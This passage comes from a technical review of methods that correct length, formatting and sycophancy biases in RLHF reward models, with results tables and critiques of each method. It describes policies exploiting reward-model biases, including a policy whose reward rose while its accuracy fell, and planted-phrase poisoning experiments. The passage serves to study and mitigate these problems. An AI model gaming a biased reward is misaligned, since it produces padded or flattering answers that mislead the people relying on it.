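| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | +0.297 | +0.015 | −0.005 |
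| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | +0.030 | +0.146 | +0.001 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | +0.022 | +0.112 | −0.007 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | −0.005 | +0.134 | −0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | −0.024 | +0.074 | −0.013 |

On AlpacaEval, the curve reversed the correlation for all three Skywork models, as in the two-prompt example, and strengthened AllenAI-Llama-8B's existing preference for short answers. On GSM8K, it pushed all four newer models towards long answers. This is probably because harder problems need longer solutions and produce more wrong ones, so across problems, longer solutions score lower. Subtracting that downward slope then adds reward for every extra token.

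The next table shows how the correction affected the selected answers. The win rates are length-controlled and compare the corrected model's choices with the original model's, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval win rate: curve | Direction | GSM8K accuracy: original | Curve | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
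| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Direction removal did better overall. Except on DeBERTa, an old model with a strong bias, its gains were below 2 points on AlpacaEval and close to zero on GSM8K. The current reward models had little within-prompt length bias to remove.

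Both methods made AllenAI-Llama-8B's selections worse. On GSM8K, curve fitting lowered accuracy by 3.6 points and direction removal by 0.2. On AlpacaEval, direction removal did more harm than curve fitting even though it brought the within-prompt correlation almost to zero, so a near-zero correlation does not guarantee better selections. The direction removed for AlpacaEval may have included some real quality. The researchers built it by comparing the two longest with the two shortest of the 64 answers to each prompt. In the maths pairs, correctness kept quality the same on both sides, but open-ended prompts have no equivalent control.

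This comparison of the two methods has some limits. Lamparth and colleagues ran curve fitting at γ = 1 without tuning it for each reward model. They chose that value because it brings the pooled correlation close to zero, and the original experiments also used one setting for all models, but a smaller γ might have avoided some of the reversals. A smaller γ could not have helped where the curve pushed a correlation further in the direction it already had, as with AllenAI-Llama-8B on both sets of prompts. The papers by Lamparth and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues share three authors and report the same experiment, so these results are not an independent test of direction removal.

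The statistical adjustment corrected scores using a curve fitted across prompts, while direction removal changed internal states using a direction fitted within prompts. The comparison did not include a curve fitted within prompts, so much of the advantage of direction removal may come from comparing answers to the same prompt, which a developer could do with scores alone.

### Fitting among answers that are equally correct

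Comparing answers within a prompt still doesn't separate length that improves an answer from length that doesn't. Where answers can be verified, a developer can fit the curve among answers with the same outcome. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, did this for a critic, a network that predicts whether a solution to a maths problem will be correct. They froze the critic and used its prediction as the reward.

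Long solutions in their data were more often wrong, so the critic's lower scores for them were partly justified. But even among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.43 between length and score. These two effects need to be separated. Suppose short solutions are correct 80% of the time and long ones 40%. Correct solutions score 0.9 if short and 0.8 if long, and wrong ones score 0.3 and 0.2. The average score is 0.78 for short solutions and 0.44 for long ones, a difference of 0.34, but only 0.10 of it is bias. Adding 0.34 to every long solution's score would put it 0.24 ahead of an equally correct short one.

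Li and colleagues sorted 512 solutions into ten bands by length and estimated the bias in each band separately for correct and incorrect solutions. They then trained a policy on the critic's score, with no KL term to hold it near the starting model. When the reward was the raw score, solutions shrank by 73% within 100 steps. With the corrected score, accuracy on AIME 2026, a hard competition, reached 29.2%, compared with a peak of 25.0% for training on verified answers. Accuracy then declined, and solutions drifted shorter or longer depending on the correction's strength, as the policy exploited small errors in the fitted curve.

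Applying a threshold to the corrected score stopped the drift. The policy received a reward of 1 if the score was above a cut-off and 0 otherwise, so a solution that had already passed gained nothing from a further change in length. Average length then stayed within 13% of its starting value. After 300 steps, accuracy across four benchmarks was 41.1%, compared with 41.8% from training on verified answers. The starting policy already had 40.0%, so neither kind of training had much effect.

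These results come from one 4-billion-parameter model and only from mathematics problems. A threshold suits problems where an answer is either right or wrong, but for an essay it would also discard the difference between an acceptable answer and an excellent one.

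## Can a reward model learn the bias separately from quality?

The statistical adjustments described so far act on a finished reward model. A developer who is still training one can instead give it a separate part for the bias, then discard that part or limit its influence before optimising a policy. Separating bias from quality is difficult because the preference labels do not show which of the two led to a response being preferred.

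### A small network that absorbs length

The product of experts, which Shen and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains a large and a small reward model together. It multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the labeller's choice and rescales the result. This is the same as adding their score gaps, so the loss for a pair is

−log σ(Δ_main + Δ_bias)

where each Δ is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score in one of the networks.

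The main network learns less from pairs that the small network already predicts correctly, because each pair has a weight of 1 − σ(Δ_main + Δ_bias). For example, if the main network scores both responses equally and the small network scores the longer one 2 points higher, the pair has a weight of 0.12 when the longer response won and 0.88 when the shorter one did. The main network therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the shorter response won.

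This loss has no length term. The small network is meant to learn length because its size and noisy input make quality hard to learn. In one set of experiments this partly worked. PPO made a chat model's answers 34% longer when it used an ordinary reward model, 33% longer with the small network alone, and 14% longer with the main network, so the small network had learned to reward length. But the main network's scores still rose with length. Across three versions, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24, from 0.26 to 0.24 and from 0.18 to 0.14.

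The small bias network can also learn quality if it has enough parameters. In tests by Shen and colleagues, a bias network with 7.1 billion parameters predicted human choices with 66.7% accuracy, almost matching the main network's 67.5%. Length alone could not give that accuracy, since Zhao and colleagues report that the longer response won only 58% of test pairs from the same collection. At 560 million parameters, the bias network's accuracy was 56.4%, about what length alone would give. These models date from 2023, but choosing a suitable size would still be a problem with newer ones.

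### Two heads on one network

ODIN, from 2024, uses a single network with two heads. A head is a final linear layer that turns the network's internal state into a score. One head produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. The loss has three parts:

1. The Bradley–Terry loss on the sum r_Q + r_L.
2. A length term, |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length), where ρ is the correlation within a training batch. It is lowest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one.
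3. The overlap between the two heads' weights, |w_Q · w_L|, which pushes the heads to use different directions in the internal state.

The developer also normalises the weights, because otherwise training could minimise the second and third parts by shrinking the quality head to zero. After training, the developer discards the length head and optimises the policy on r_Q alone.

*ODIN* tested this with Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023, and OpenAssistant, a set of human-ranked conversations. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. In the earlier comparison at equal length, ODIN's policies had higher win scores from 210 tokens upwards, even though the best ordinary policies came from a larger search. Eight students, whose guidelines listed brevity among the criteria, also preferred ODIN's policies to others of similar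 length.

ODIN's quality head still favours longer responses, despite the near-zero correlation. ODIN's length term compares the preferred responses in a batch with one another, and the rejected responses with one another. Most of these responses answer different prompts, so the term controls the correlation across the pooled responses but not among responses to the same prompt. On test pairs, the quality head was right 82.4% of the time when labellers had preferred the longer response, but only 45.4% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. Labellers preferred the longer response in 66% of pairs, so by these figures ODIN chose it about 73% of the time. The ordinary reward model chose it about 78% of the time, so ODIN removed less than half of the excess over the labellers' rate.

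### Putting length back where the prompt calls for it

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that suppressing length for every prompt loses accuracy because some questions call for longer answers. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps the length head and adds a third head that reads only the prompt and sets a weight w(x):

r = r_Q + w(x) · r_L

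Suppose a longer answer scores 0.3 lower on quality than a shorter one and 1 higher on length. It scores 0.3 higher overall if length has a weight of 0.6, as might suit a request for an essay, but 0.2 lower if the weight is 0.1, as might suit a factual question. The training loss combines the Bradley–Terry loss on r, the same loss on each of the first two heads separately, and ODIN's correlation and overlap terms.

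Bu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B reward models on WebGPT to compare ALBM with two alternatives, ODIN and ordinary training on data balanced for length by Singhal and colleagues' method. They split the test pairs by whether labellers had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. They call the pairs where labellers preferred the longer answer "length-sensitive", but that preference does not show that the prompt needed a longer answer.

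| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors where longer answer won | Errors where shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing and ODIN more than doubled the errors on pairs where the longer answer had won, and this outweighed their gains on the other pairs. ALBM added fewer errors on the first group and was the only correction to raise overall accuracy.

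The researchers then trained a policy with PPO against each reward model. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model gave answers averaging 261 tokens, and GPT-4o compared the other policies' answers with these. The last three columns give the other policies' percentages of wins, ties and losses.

| Policy | Average tokens | All prompts | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
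| Starting model | 198 | 16 / 34 / 50 | 12 / 36 / 52 | 20 / 32 / 48 |
| Length-balanced data | 125 | 25 / 30 / 45 | 20 / 24 / 56 | 30 / 36 / 34 |
| ODIN | 206 | 28 / 41 / 31 | 26 / 34 / 40 | 30 / 48 / 22 |
| ALBM | 228 | 37 / 35 / 28 | 40 / 30 / 30 | 34 / 40 / 26 |

Balancing seems to have over-corrected here. The policy gave much shorter answers than the starting model and lost most often on prompts where labellers had preferred the longer answer. ODIN also lost on those prompts but did better on the rest. ALBM won more often than it lost on both sets of prompts.

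ALBM's lead over the ordinary reward model is less certain. GPT-4o may favour longer answers, which would hurt ODIN and balancing more than ALBM. The test also seems small. Every percentage for the two groups is an even number, which suggests 50 prompts in each. With so few prompts, 37 wins against 28 losses could easily be chance. In four other tests of reward model accuracy, with different datasets or base models, ALBM beat ODIN and balancing every time but beat the ordinary reward model only once.

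It is also unclear how much the prompt-dependent weight contributes. On four categories of forum questions, ALBM's reliance on length followed the human pattern more closely than the ordinary model's or ODIN's did. But Bu and colleagues did not compare ALBM with a version that gives length the same reduced weight for every prompt, which might have had much the same effect. ALBM also learns the weight from the original labels, so if labellers overvalue length in essays, ALBM will too.

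### Learning the shape of the bias

ODIN's correlation term measures only the straight-line relationship between score and length. Suppose three equally good answers of 50, 150 and 250 tokens score 0, 1 and 0. The correlation is zero, yet the reward model prefers the medium answer. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used ODIN to choose the best of eight responses. ODIN chose fewer very long responses than the ordinary reward model, but mostly replaced them with medium-length responses rather than short ones.

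Their own method, FiMi-RM, learns the curve before removing it:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, bias included.
2. Train a small network to predict that model's scores from length alone. It receives the token count as a set of 32 numbers, so it can fit a curve. The training maximises the correlation between the predicted scores r̂ and the actual scores r.
3. Continue training the reward model on the Bradley–Terry loss plus |ρ(r, r̂)|, which penalises any correlation with the fitted curve. Every eight steps, training switches between the reward model and the small network, so that the curve keeps up as the bias changes.

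The levelling-off described earlier began at about 100 tokens. For a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, the correction hardly changed overall accuracy. It lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 73.6% when the longer response was preferred and raised it from 56.9% to 65.7% when the shorter one was.

The researchers then used each reward model to relabel 8,000 preference pairs and trained policies on them with DPO. The policies trained on FiMi-RM's labels had length-controlled win rates 2 to 4 points higher than those trained on the ordinary reward model's labels, and their answers were about 30% shorter. With best-of-8 sampling, the gains were about 4 points.

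This curve, like the one Huang and colleagues subtract, includes any part of the length effect that reflects quality. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may depend on length.

### Why ODIN's results differ

ODIN did worse in both re-implementations than in its original tests.

| | Original | Bu and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | OpenAssistant | WebGPT | HH-RLHF |
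| Base model | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma2-9B |
| Accuracy, ordinary → ODIN | 70.1% → 69.2% | 62.2% → 57.9% | 70.1% → 70.1%, 66.4% → 67.8% |
| Use of the reward | PPO and ReMax, many settings | PPO, one checkpoint | Best-of-8 and DPO |
| Result against the ordinary reward model | Higher scores at equal length | 28% wins, 31% losses | Length-controlled win rate up by 0.4 to 3.1 points |

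Part of the difference comes from the evaluation. *ODIN* compared policies at equal length and took the best of many runs. Bu and colleagues compared one policy of each kind. The ODIN policy's answers averaged 55 fewer tokens, so a judge that favours long answers would have marked them down. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for length, but in their DPO test the reward model could affect the policy only by reversing labels on existing pairs. ODIN's gains in that test were under 1 point.

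The effect of the correction also varied with the data. The next table shows how often each reward model chose the longer response, estimated from its accuracy on pairs where the longer response had won and on pairs where the shorter one had won.

| Data and base model | Labellers | Ordinary | ODIN | Other corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, Vicuna-7B | 66% | 78% | 73% | |
| WebGPT, Vicuna-7B | 59% | 74% | 48% | Balanced data 48%, ALBM 60% |
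| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 65% | 63% | FiMi-RM 57% |
| HH-RLHF, Gemma2-9B | 58% | 69% | 63% | FiMi-RM 54% |

Judged by how often labellers chose the longer response, ODIN removed too little length bias on OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF and too much on WebGPT. The pooled correlation was close to zero on both OpenAssistant and WebGPT, so it did not show these errors. ALBM and FiMi-RM came closer to the labellers' rates, but matching those rates does not prove that a correction is right. Labellers may overvalue length, and a reward model can match their average while choosing the longer response on the wrong prompts.

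### Penalising dependence on a named feature

Correlation works better for a quantity such as length than for a category such as a review's topic. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) start from the more general requirement that changing only the unwanted feature should not change the score. Enforcing this directly would require edited versions of each response, which they consider hard to produce. They instead require scores to have the same distribution whatever the feature's value, a weaker condition that follows from the first.

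Their method sorts responses into bins by the feature and minimises

Bradley–Terry loss + λ · Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

where the sum covers all pairs of bins. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, is a measure of the distance between two distributions. Because it compares whole distributions, it would detect the preference for medium lengths that a correlation can miss.

Equal distributions are the right target only if quality is distributed equally across the bins. A "conditional" version relaxes this assumption by applying the penalty to preferred and rejected responses separately, so longer responses can still score higher on average if labellers prefer them more often.

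To test the method on agreement, Wang and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. After PPO against an ordinary reward model, 93% of test prompts had the phrase in all 50 sampled answers. The unconditional penalty reduced this share to 63%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 20%. But the user's suggested answer was correct in every prompt, so the phrase was always true. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can suppress a stock phrase, but it doesn't show whether the penalty can separate deserved agreement from flattery.

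The conditional penalty can also destroy useful signal. The researchers trained classifiers of film reviews on data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as comedy. For comedy, the conditional penalty cut the measured bias from 20.1 to 8.0, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned comedy fell from 75.8% to 56.4%, not far above guessing. The unconditional penalty left more bias (12.4) but raised that accuracy to 89.5%. But on restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty removed most of the bias and reached accuracies of 97% or more, so a developer would have to test both versions.

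Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, penalise information about the feature inside the network. Their method, DIR, needs a label for each pair, such as whether the preferred response is the longer one. A small classifier learns to predict this label from the difference between the two responses' internal states. The reward model then minimises

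Bradley–Terry loss + λ · (average log q(own label) − average log q(labels from the batch))

where q is the probability that the classifier assigns. The term in brackets estimates an upper bound on the mutual information between the internal state and the label, a measure of dependence that includes nonlinear relationships. It falls to zero when the classifier can do no better on a pair's own label than on labels taken from other pairs. This is stricter than necessary, because a network can represent length without using it in the score.

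DIR almost eliminated a bias toward lists that the researchers had planted. In 1.4% of the training pairs, they falsely labelled a list as better than the same text without one. The ordinary reward model preferred lists 92.5% of the time, and the one trained with DIR preferred them 52.0% of the time.

For length, it lowered the correlation only from 0.533 to 0.468, though this was still the lowest of the methods tested. The remaining correlation may not be bias, because the preferred examples in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, and the correlation pools responses to many prompts. As described earlier, Fein and colleagues found that some current reward models penalised length when correctness was held fixed, even though their pooled correlations were positive.

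The policies trained against DIR did improve. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with PPO against DIR averaged 66.2% over nine benchmarks, compared with 63.9% for ALBM, 63.1% for the product of experts and 61.4% for a fixed length penalty. On a separate set of open-ended prompts, the DIR policy's answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 722 for ALBM.

Correcting two biases at once weakened both corrections. Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 40% of training responses, more often to preferred ones, then tested the reward models on pairs where only the worse response contained it. The ordinary model chose correctly 82.6% of the time. A penalty on the phrase raised this to 88.6%, but adding a length penalty lowered it to 84.4%. The model with both penalties also had a higher correlation with length (0.445) than the model with only the length penalty (0.424). It still did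 better than the ordinary model on both measures.

### Splitting the internal state without naming the bias

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming a feature at all. Their method, CausalRM, compresses the network's internal state into two sets of variables. The first, z_c, should contain the causes of human preference, and only z_c determines the reward. The second, z_nc, should contain everything else. The loss combines four aims:

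- The reward computed from z_c should predict the labellers' choices.
- Both sets should stay compressed, which discourages z_c from keeping unnecessary detail.
- Together, the two sets should contain enough information to reconstruct the original internal state.
- A separate head tries to predict the labellers' choices from z_nc, while the rest of the network learns to make this impossible.

The last aim causes a problem when labellers favour long answers. Length then helps to predict their choices, so the training pushes information about length out of z_nc. The reconstruction term encourages the model to keep that information in z_c, where it can affect the reward. Compression works against this, but it also applies to real signs of quality. The method can separate features that predict labellers' choices from those that don't, but this doesn't isolate spurious features, which by definition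 predict those choices too.

CausalRM nevertheless did well in tests. Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. On test pairs in which the phrase appeared at random, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy compared with one trained on clean data, while CausalRM lost 1.7. CausalRM's average score also varied little with the length of mathematical solutions, while the other reward models gave lower scores to long ones. The solutions were for different problems, so some of that difference may have reflected difficulty instead of length.

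In mathematics, PPO against CausalRM raised accuracy from 66.9% to 74.0%, while PPO against an ordinary reward model raised it to 67.8%. InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the internal state without splitting it, lowered accuracy to 48.0%, even though the policy's reward kept rising. Compression without a named bias therefore does not guarantee that the policy will improve.

### What the developer has to know beforehand

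ODIN, ALBM and FiMi-RM need the bias expressed as a number for every response, Wang and colleagues' method needs it as a category or bin, and DIR needs it as a label for every pair. These are easy to supply for length. For agreement with false claims, supplying them requires the same imperfect detectors as a sycophancy penalty. The experiments avoided this problem by planting an exact phrase.

None of these methods directly corrects a bias that the developer has not named. In the earlier notation, r = q + bφ + cψ, they penalise the reward's dependence on φ and change the reward for the unnoticed feature ψ only to the extent that ψ is correlated with φ. A penalty on length might reduce the reward for headings, because long answers tend to have more of them, but leave the reward for a confident tone unchanged.

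The product of experts doesn't require measuring the feature, but it assumes that the bias is easier to learn than quality. The main network would probably still learn a subtle bias, such as a preference for flattering but plausible reasoning. The small network might learn an obvious sign of real quality, such as replying in the user's language, which would then be lost when the developer discarded that network.

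CausalRM requires neither a feature nor a difference in difficulty, so it is the most promising design for biases that nobody has noticed. But the direct evidence that it removes biases covers only length and a planted phrase, both of which the researchers already knew to look for.

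## Does training on debiased data work?

The methods in the previous section change how a reward model learns from preference pairs. A developer can instead keep ordinary training and change the pairs, so that length or agreement no longer predicts which response is preferred. This also works for DPO, which has no separate reward model to correct. The main risk is that the model learns something unintended from the changed pairs.

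### What each kind of pair teaches

Suppose a user asks why bread rises. Answer A explains that yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps. Answer B is only "Because of the yeast." A labeller prefers A, which is longer and more informative, so a reward model could learn from this pair to reward information, length or both. The table shows what five changes to the data would do.

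| Change | Effect on the example | What the reward model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Drop pairs until lengths balance | The developer may delete the pair, because the longer answer won | Nothing, not even that the explanation made A better |
| Add a pair that differs only in length | A beats a padded copy of itself | Padding lowers the score |
| Add a pair that differs only in quality | A beats an equally long answer that credits the salt | Accuracy matters when length is equal |
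| Add a tie | A and its padded copy each win half the time | Padding makes no difference |
| Reweight existing pairs | The pair counts for less, and pairs won by the shorter answer count for more | Length matters less, and so may anything else these pairs have in common |

The second and fourth rows use the same two answers but have different effects. Here, m is the padded copy's score minus A's. If the padded copy is always the loser, the loss is −log σ(−m), and its gradient with respect to m is σ(m), so training lowers m. The gradient is 0.88 at m = 2 and still 0.5 at m = 0, so training continues past neutrality and the model learns to penalize length. For a tie, the loss averages over both possible winners, and the gradient is ½ tanh(m/2). This is 0.38 at m = 2 and zero at m = 0. It is negative when the padded copy scores below A, so training then raises m.

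It may be right for a reward model to penalize padding slightly, since padding wastes the reader's time. But if the padded answer loses every comparison, the model can't learn from those comparisons how small the penalty should be, or that it should apply to padding and not to longer answers with more content.

### Deleting pairs

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on the length-balanced data described earlier. Its accuracy on WebGPT was 52.6%, down from 61.5% without balancing. Always choosing the longer answer would have been more accurate than the balanced model, at 55.7%.

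Lost data is probably not the main cause. Evening out a 55.7% majority means deleting at least 11% of the pairs, and probably more to balance every length difference, but a modest cut like that should not reduce a working model's accuracy to near chance. More likely, the original model had learned little apart from length, so balancing the data removed most of the signal it relied on. These results are old, and the size of the loss varies. When Bu and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy fell by only about 3 points, although the resulting policy's responses became too short.

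Deleting examples with an unwanted feature does more harm when the feature is common. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B and tested them on pairs of answers that were identical except for bold type or a list. They compared ordinary training with two remedies. The first deleted every pair in which a response contained bold type or a list, which removed 57% of the data. The second kept all the data and used a two-headed model like ODIN, adapted to count bold words and list items. The last four columns give accuracy on the parts of RewardBench, after the researchers removed test pairs in which formatting might determine the result.

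| Training | Prefers bold | Prefers list | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two heads | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deleting pairs removed the bias but lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points in every category. The two-headed model removed about as much bias with almost no loss of accuracy, so the deleted pairs contained useful information.

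Deletion also has to be nearly complete, because very few examples can create a formatting bias. In the experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues took data without formatting and added pairs in which a formatted answer was preferred. They also tested bold type and smaller shares of added pairs.

| Share of added pairs | Prefers bold | Prefers list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
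| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A share of 0.14% is roughly 100 pairs. These pairs probably had more effect than the same number of natural pairs would, because their two answers differed only in formatting. Even so, a filter that missed a few hundred natural pairs in which the formatted answer won could leave a noticeable bias.

The researchers also argue that even thorough deletion is not enough. They cite the remaining 57.5% preference for bold type and a policy that used more bold type and lists after DPO with this reward model. Neither finding is strong evidence. With 200 test pairs, 57.5% is only just distinguishable from 50%, and the deletion run in the first table gave 49.0%. The policy may have used more formatting because its formatted answers were also its better ones.

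### Making the biased answer lose

If a few hundred pairs can create a bias, a few hundred should be able to counter one. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this on four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public dataset, Skywork v0.2. They took pairs in which neither response showed a given bias, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to show it, and left the preferred response and the labels unchanged. In the bread example, "Because of the yeast" would become three sentences of padding and still be labelled as rejected. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each of five features and trained the reward models further on them.

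The table gives the change in skew and miscalibration after training, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Skew is how often the reward model prefers the version with the added feature. Miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the majority choice of three people.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
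| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| List structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

Averaged over the five features, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. But agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon, and the vagueness result needs some caution because the three judges of those pairs were the researchers themselves.

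The results for length show that the method does not teach reward models when people prefer the longer version. The reward models had preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, so a fall of 15 points was in the right direction, but miscalibration hardly changed. If every changed choice was a switch from the longer version to the shorter one, about 9 of the 15 points were on pairs where people preferred the shorter version and 6 were on pairs where they preferred the longer one. A reward model that switched its choice on random pairs would have done about as well. The same calculation for jargon puts 21 of 26 points on pairs where people preferred the plain version, which is also close to chance because people preferred that version almost 80% of the time.

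These figures are rough because the intervals are wide, but they suggest that training lowered the models' preference for each feature whether or not people wanted it in a given response. This works well for features people rarely want, such as needless jargon. It works less well for length, and it can do harm with lists and agreement, which the models had not favored more than people did before training.

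Training against length, jargon and vagueness biases together worked almost as well as training against each alone. With 500 pairs for each bias, skew fell to 45.2% for length, about 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness, and average accuracy on RewardBench fell by about 0.9 points. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy on these reward models, so the effect on a chat model's answers is unknown.

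In every added pair, GPT-4o had rewritten the losing response, so a reward model could reduce its loss by learning to give GPT-4o's style lower rewards. The skew test would not detect this, because GPT-4o had rewritten both versions of each test answer. The concern is plausible because reward models do respond to the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical a response was of each of ten language models and compared this with its reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but all five reward models had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

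Training on debiased data can also leave untargeted biases in place or make them worse. Zhang and colleagues compared FsfairX, a 2024 reward model, with OffsetBias, which other researchers made by training FsfairX further on data meant to counter several biases, but not formatting biases. The preference for bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84.0%.

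### Editing length and content separately

Kim and colleagues used two kinds of edited pair to teach the reward model both what to reward and what to ignore. They began with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was the longer one. GPT-4o-mini then edited either the length or the content of the responses. The test described earlier, which checks whether changing only the length reverses the reward model's choice, flagged 47% of the pairs as length-biased.

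Suppose the reward model preferred response A to response B, but prefers B once an editor has cut A to B's length. The researchers then add B paired with the shortened A to the training data, with B as the winner. They also add A paired with an equally long but less informative or less accurate version of itself, with A as the winner. This produced about 412,000 training pairs, roughly eight for every original one.

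They trained reward models on these pairs and then used PPO to train 3-billion-parameter policies. The table compares the policies' AlpacaEval answers with those of Llama-2-7B-chat.

| Reward model used for PPO | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.0% | 25.7% | 2,061 |
| Ordinary | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
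| Edited pairs, new reward model | 36.1% | 30.7% | 1,072 |
| Edited pairs, ordinary reward model trained further | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

The length-controlled win rate nearly doubled, but much of that gain depends on the statistical adjustment, since the ordinary win rate rose by only 4 points. Even that small rise is encouraging, because the answers were about half as long and AI judges tend to favour long answers. Brevity alone does not explain the improvement, because ODIN's policy was just as brief and did much worse. That result may not be typical of ODIN, which did better in the other comparisons.

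The reward models look much weaker than the policies. On RewardBench, where random guessing would score 50%, the ordinary model scored 48.6% and the best corrected one 50.6%. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer, accuracy rose from 24.9% to about 50%. The correction therefore seems to have removed a strong preference for length without adding much ability to recognise the better answer. Kim and colleagues do not report accuracy on pairs in which people preferred the much longer answer, where over-correction would appear.

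The new labels are also questionable. People or AI judges originally preferred A, and B is relabeled as the winner only because a 3-billion-parameter model changed its ranking after an edit. If that model ranks answers almost at random, many of its changes will be random too, and a rate of 47% would not be surprising even without a length bias. The models are based on OpenLLaMA, which dates from 2023, and nobody has yet shown that the method gives similar gains with a strong reward model.

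RRM, which Liu, Xiong and colleagues published in 2025, also adds pairs, including neutral ones in which neither response should win. Kim and colleagues object that RRM perturbs length without controlling it, so it may make the reward model less sensitive to style in general without separating wordiness from content. Their own approach controls length by relying on an editor that can change either wordiness or content without changing the other.

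### Adding ties

Neutral pairs have a clearer theory behind them. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (2026) introduced tie training, and Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) summarise and extend its theory in *Selective Tie Learning*. They describe two ways in which a spurious feature gains influence during DPO. Preferred answers may have more of the feature on average, as when labellers favour long answers. Or the feature may correlate with real differences in quality, so that the model attributes part of those differences to it. Both effects come from the data distribution, so collecting more pairs of the same kind does not help.

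A tie avoids both problems. Its two responses are equally good and differ only in the spurious feature, and each is labeled the winner half the time. In these pairs, the feature therefore doesn't predict the winner, and there is no difference in quality that training could misattribute to it. In a simplified model, where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, adding ties provably reduces the policy's reliance on the spurious ones.

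Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives A and its padded copy the same score. Moya and colleagues therefore train a model on the original pairs, score every candidate tie with it, and keep the ties with the largest gap between the two responses' scores. A more exact method estimates how much training on each tie would reduce the bias, but it needs gradients and an estimate of the loss function's curvature. Choosing ties by score gap did about as well in most of their tests.

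They tested it by training a 1-billion-parameter language model with DPO on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model chose between two hotels. Quality depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, but seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, also predicted the better hotel during training. In the second, the safer of two responses was always the right choice and usually contained more emojis. The researchers reversed both correlations at test time. Choosing 500 ties by score gap instead of at random raised accuracy from 74.6% to 92.1% for hotels and from 59.3% to 68.4% for emojis. For hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones.

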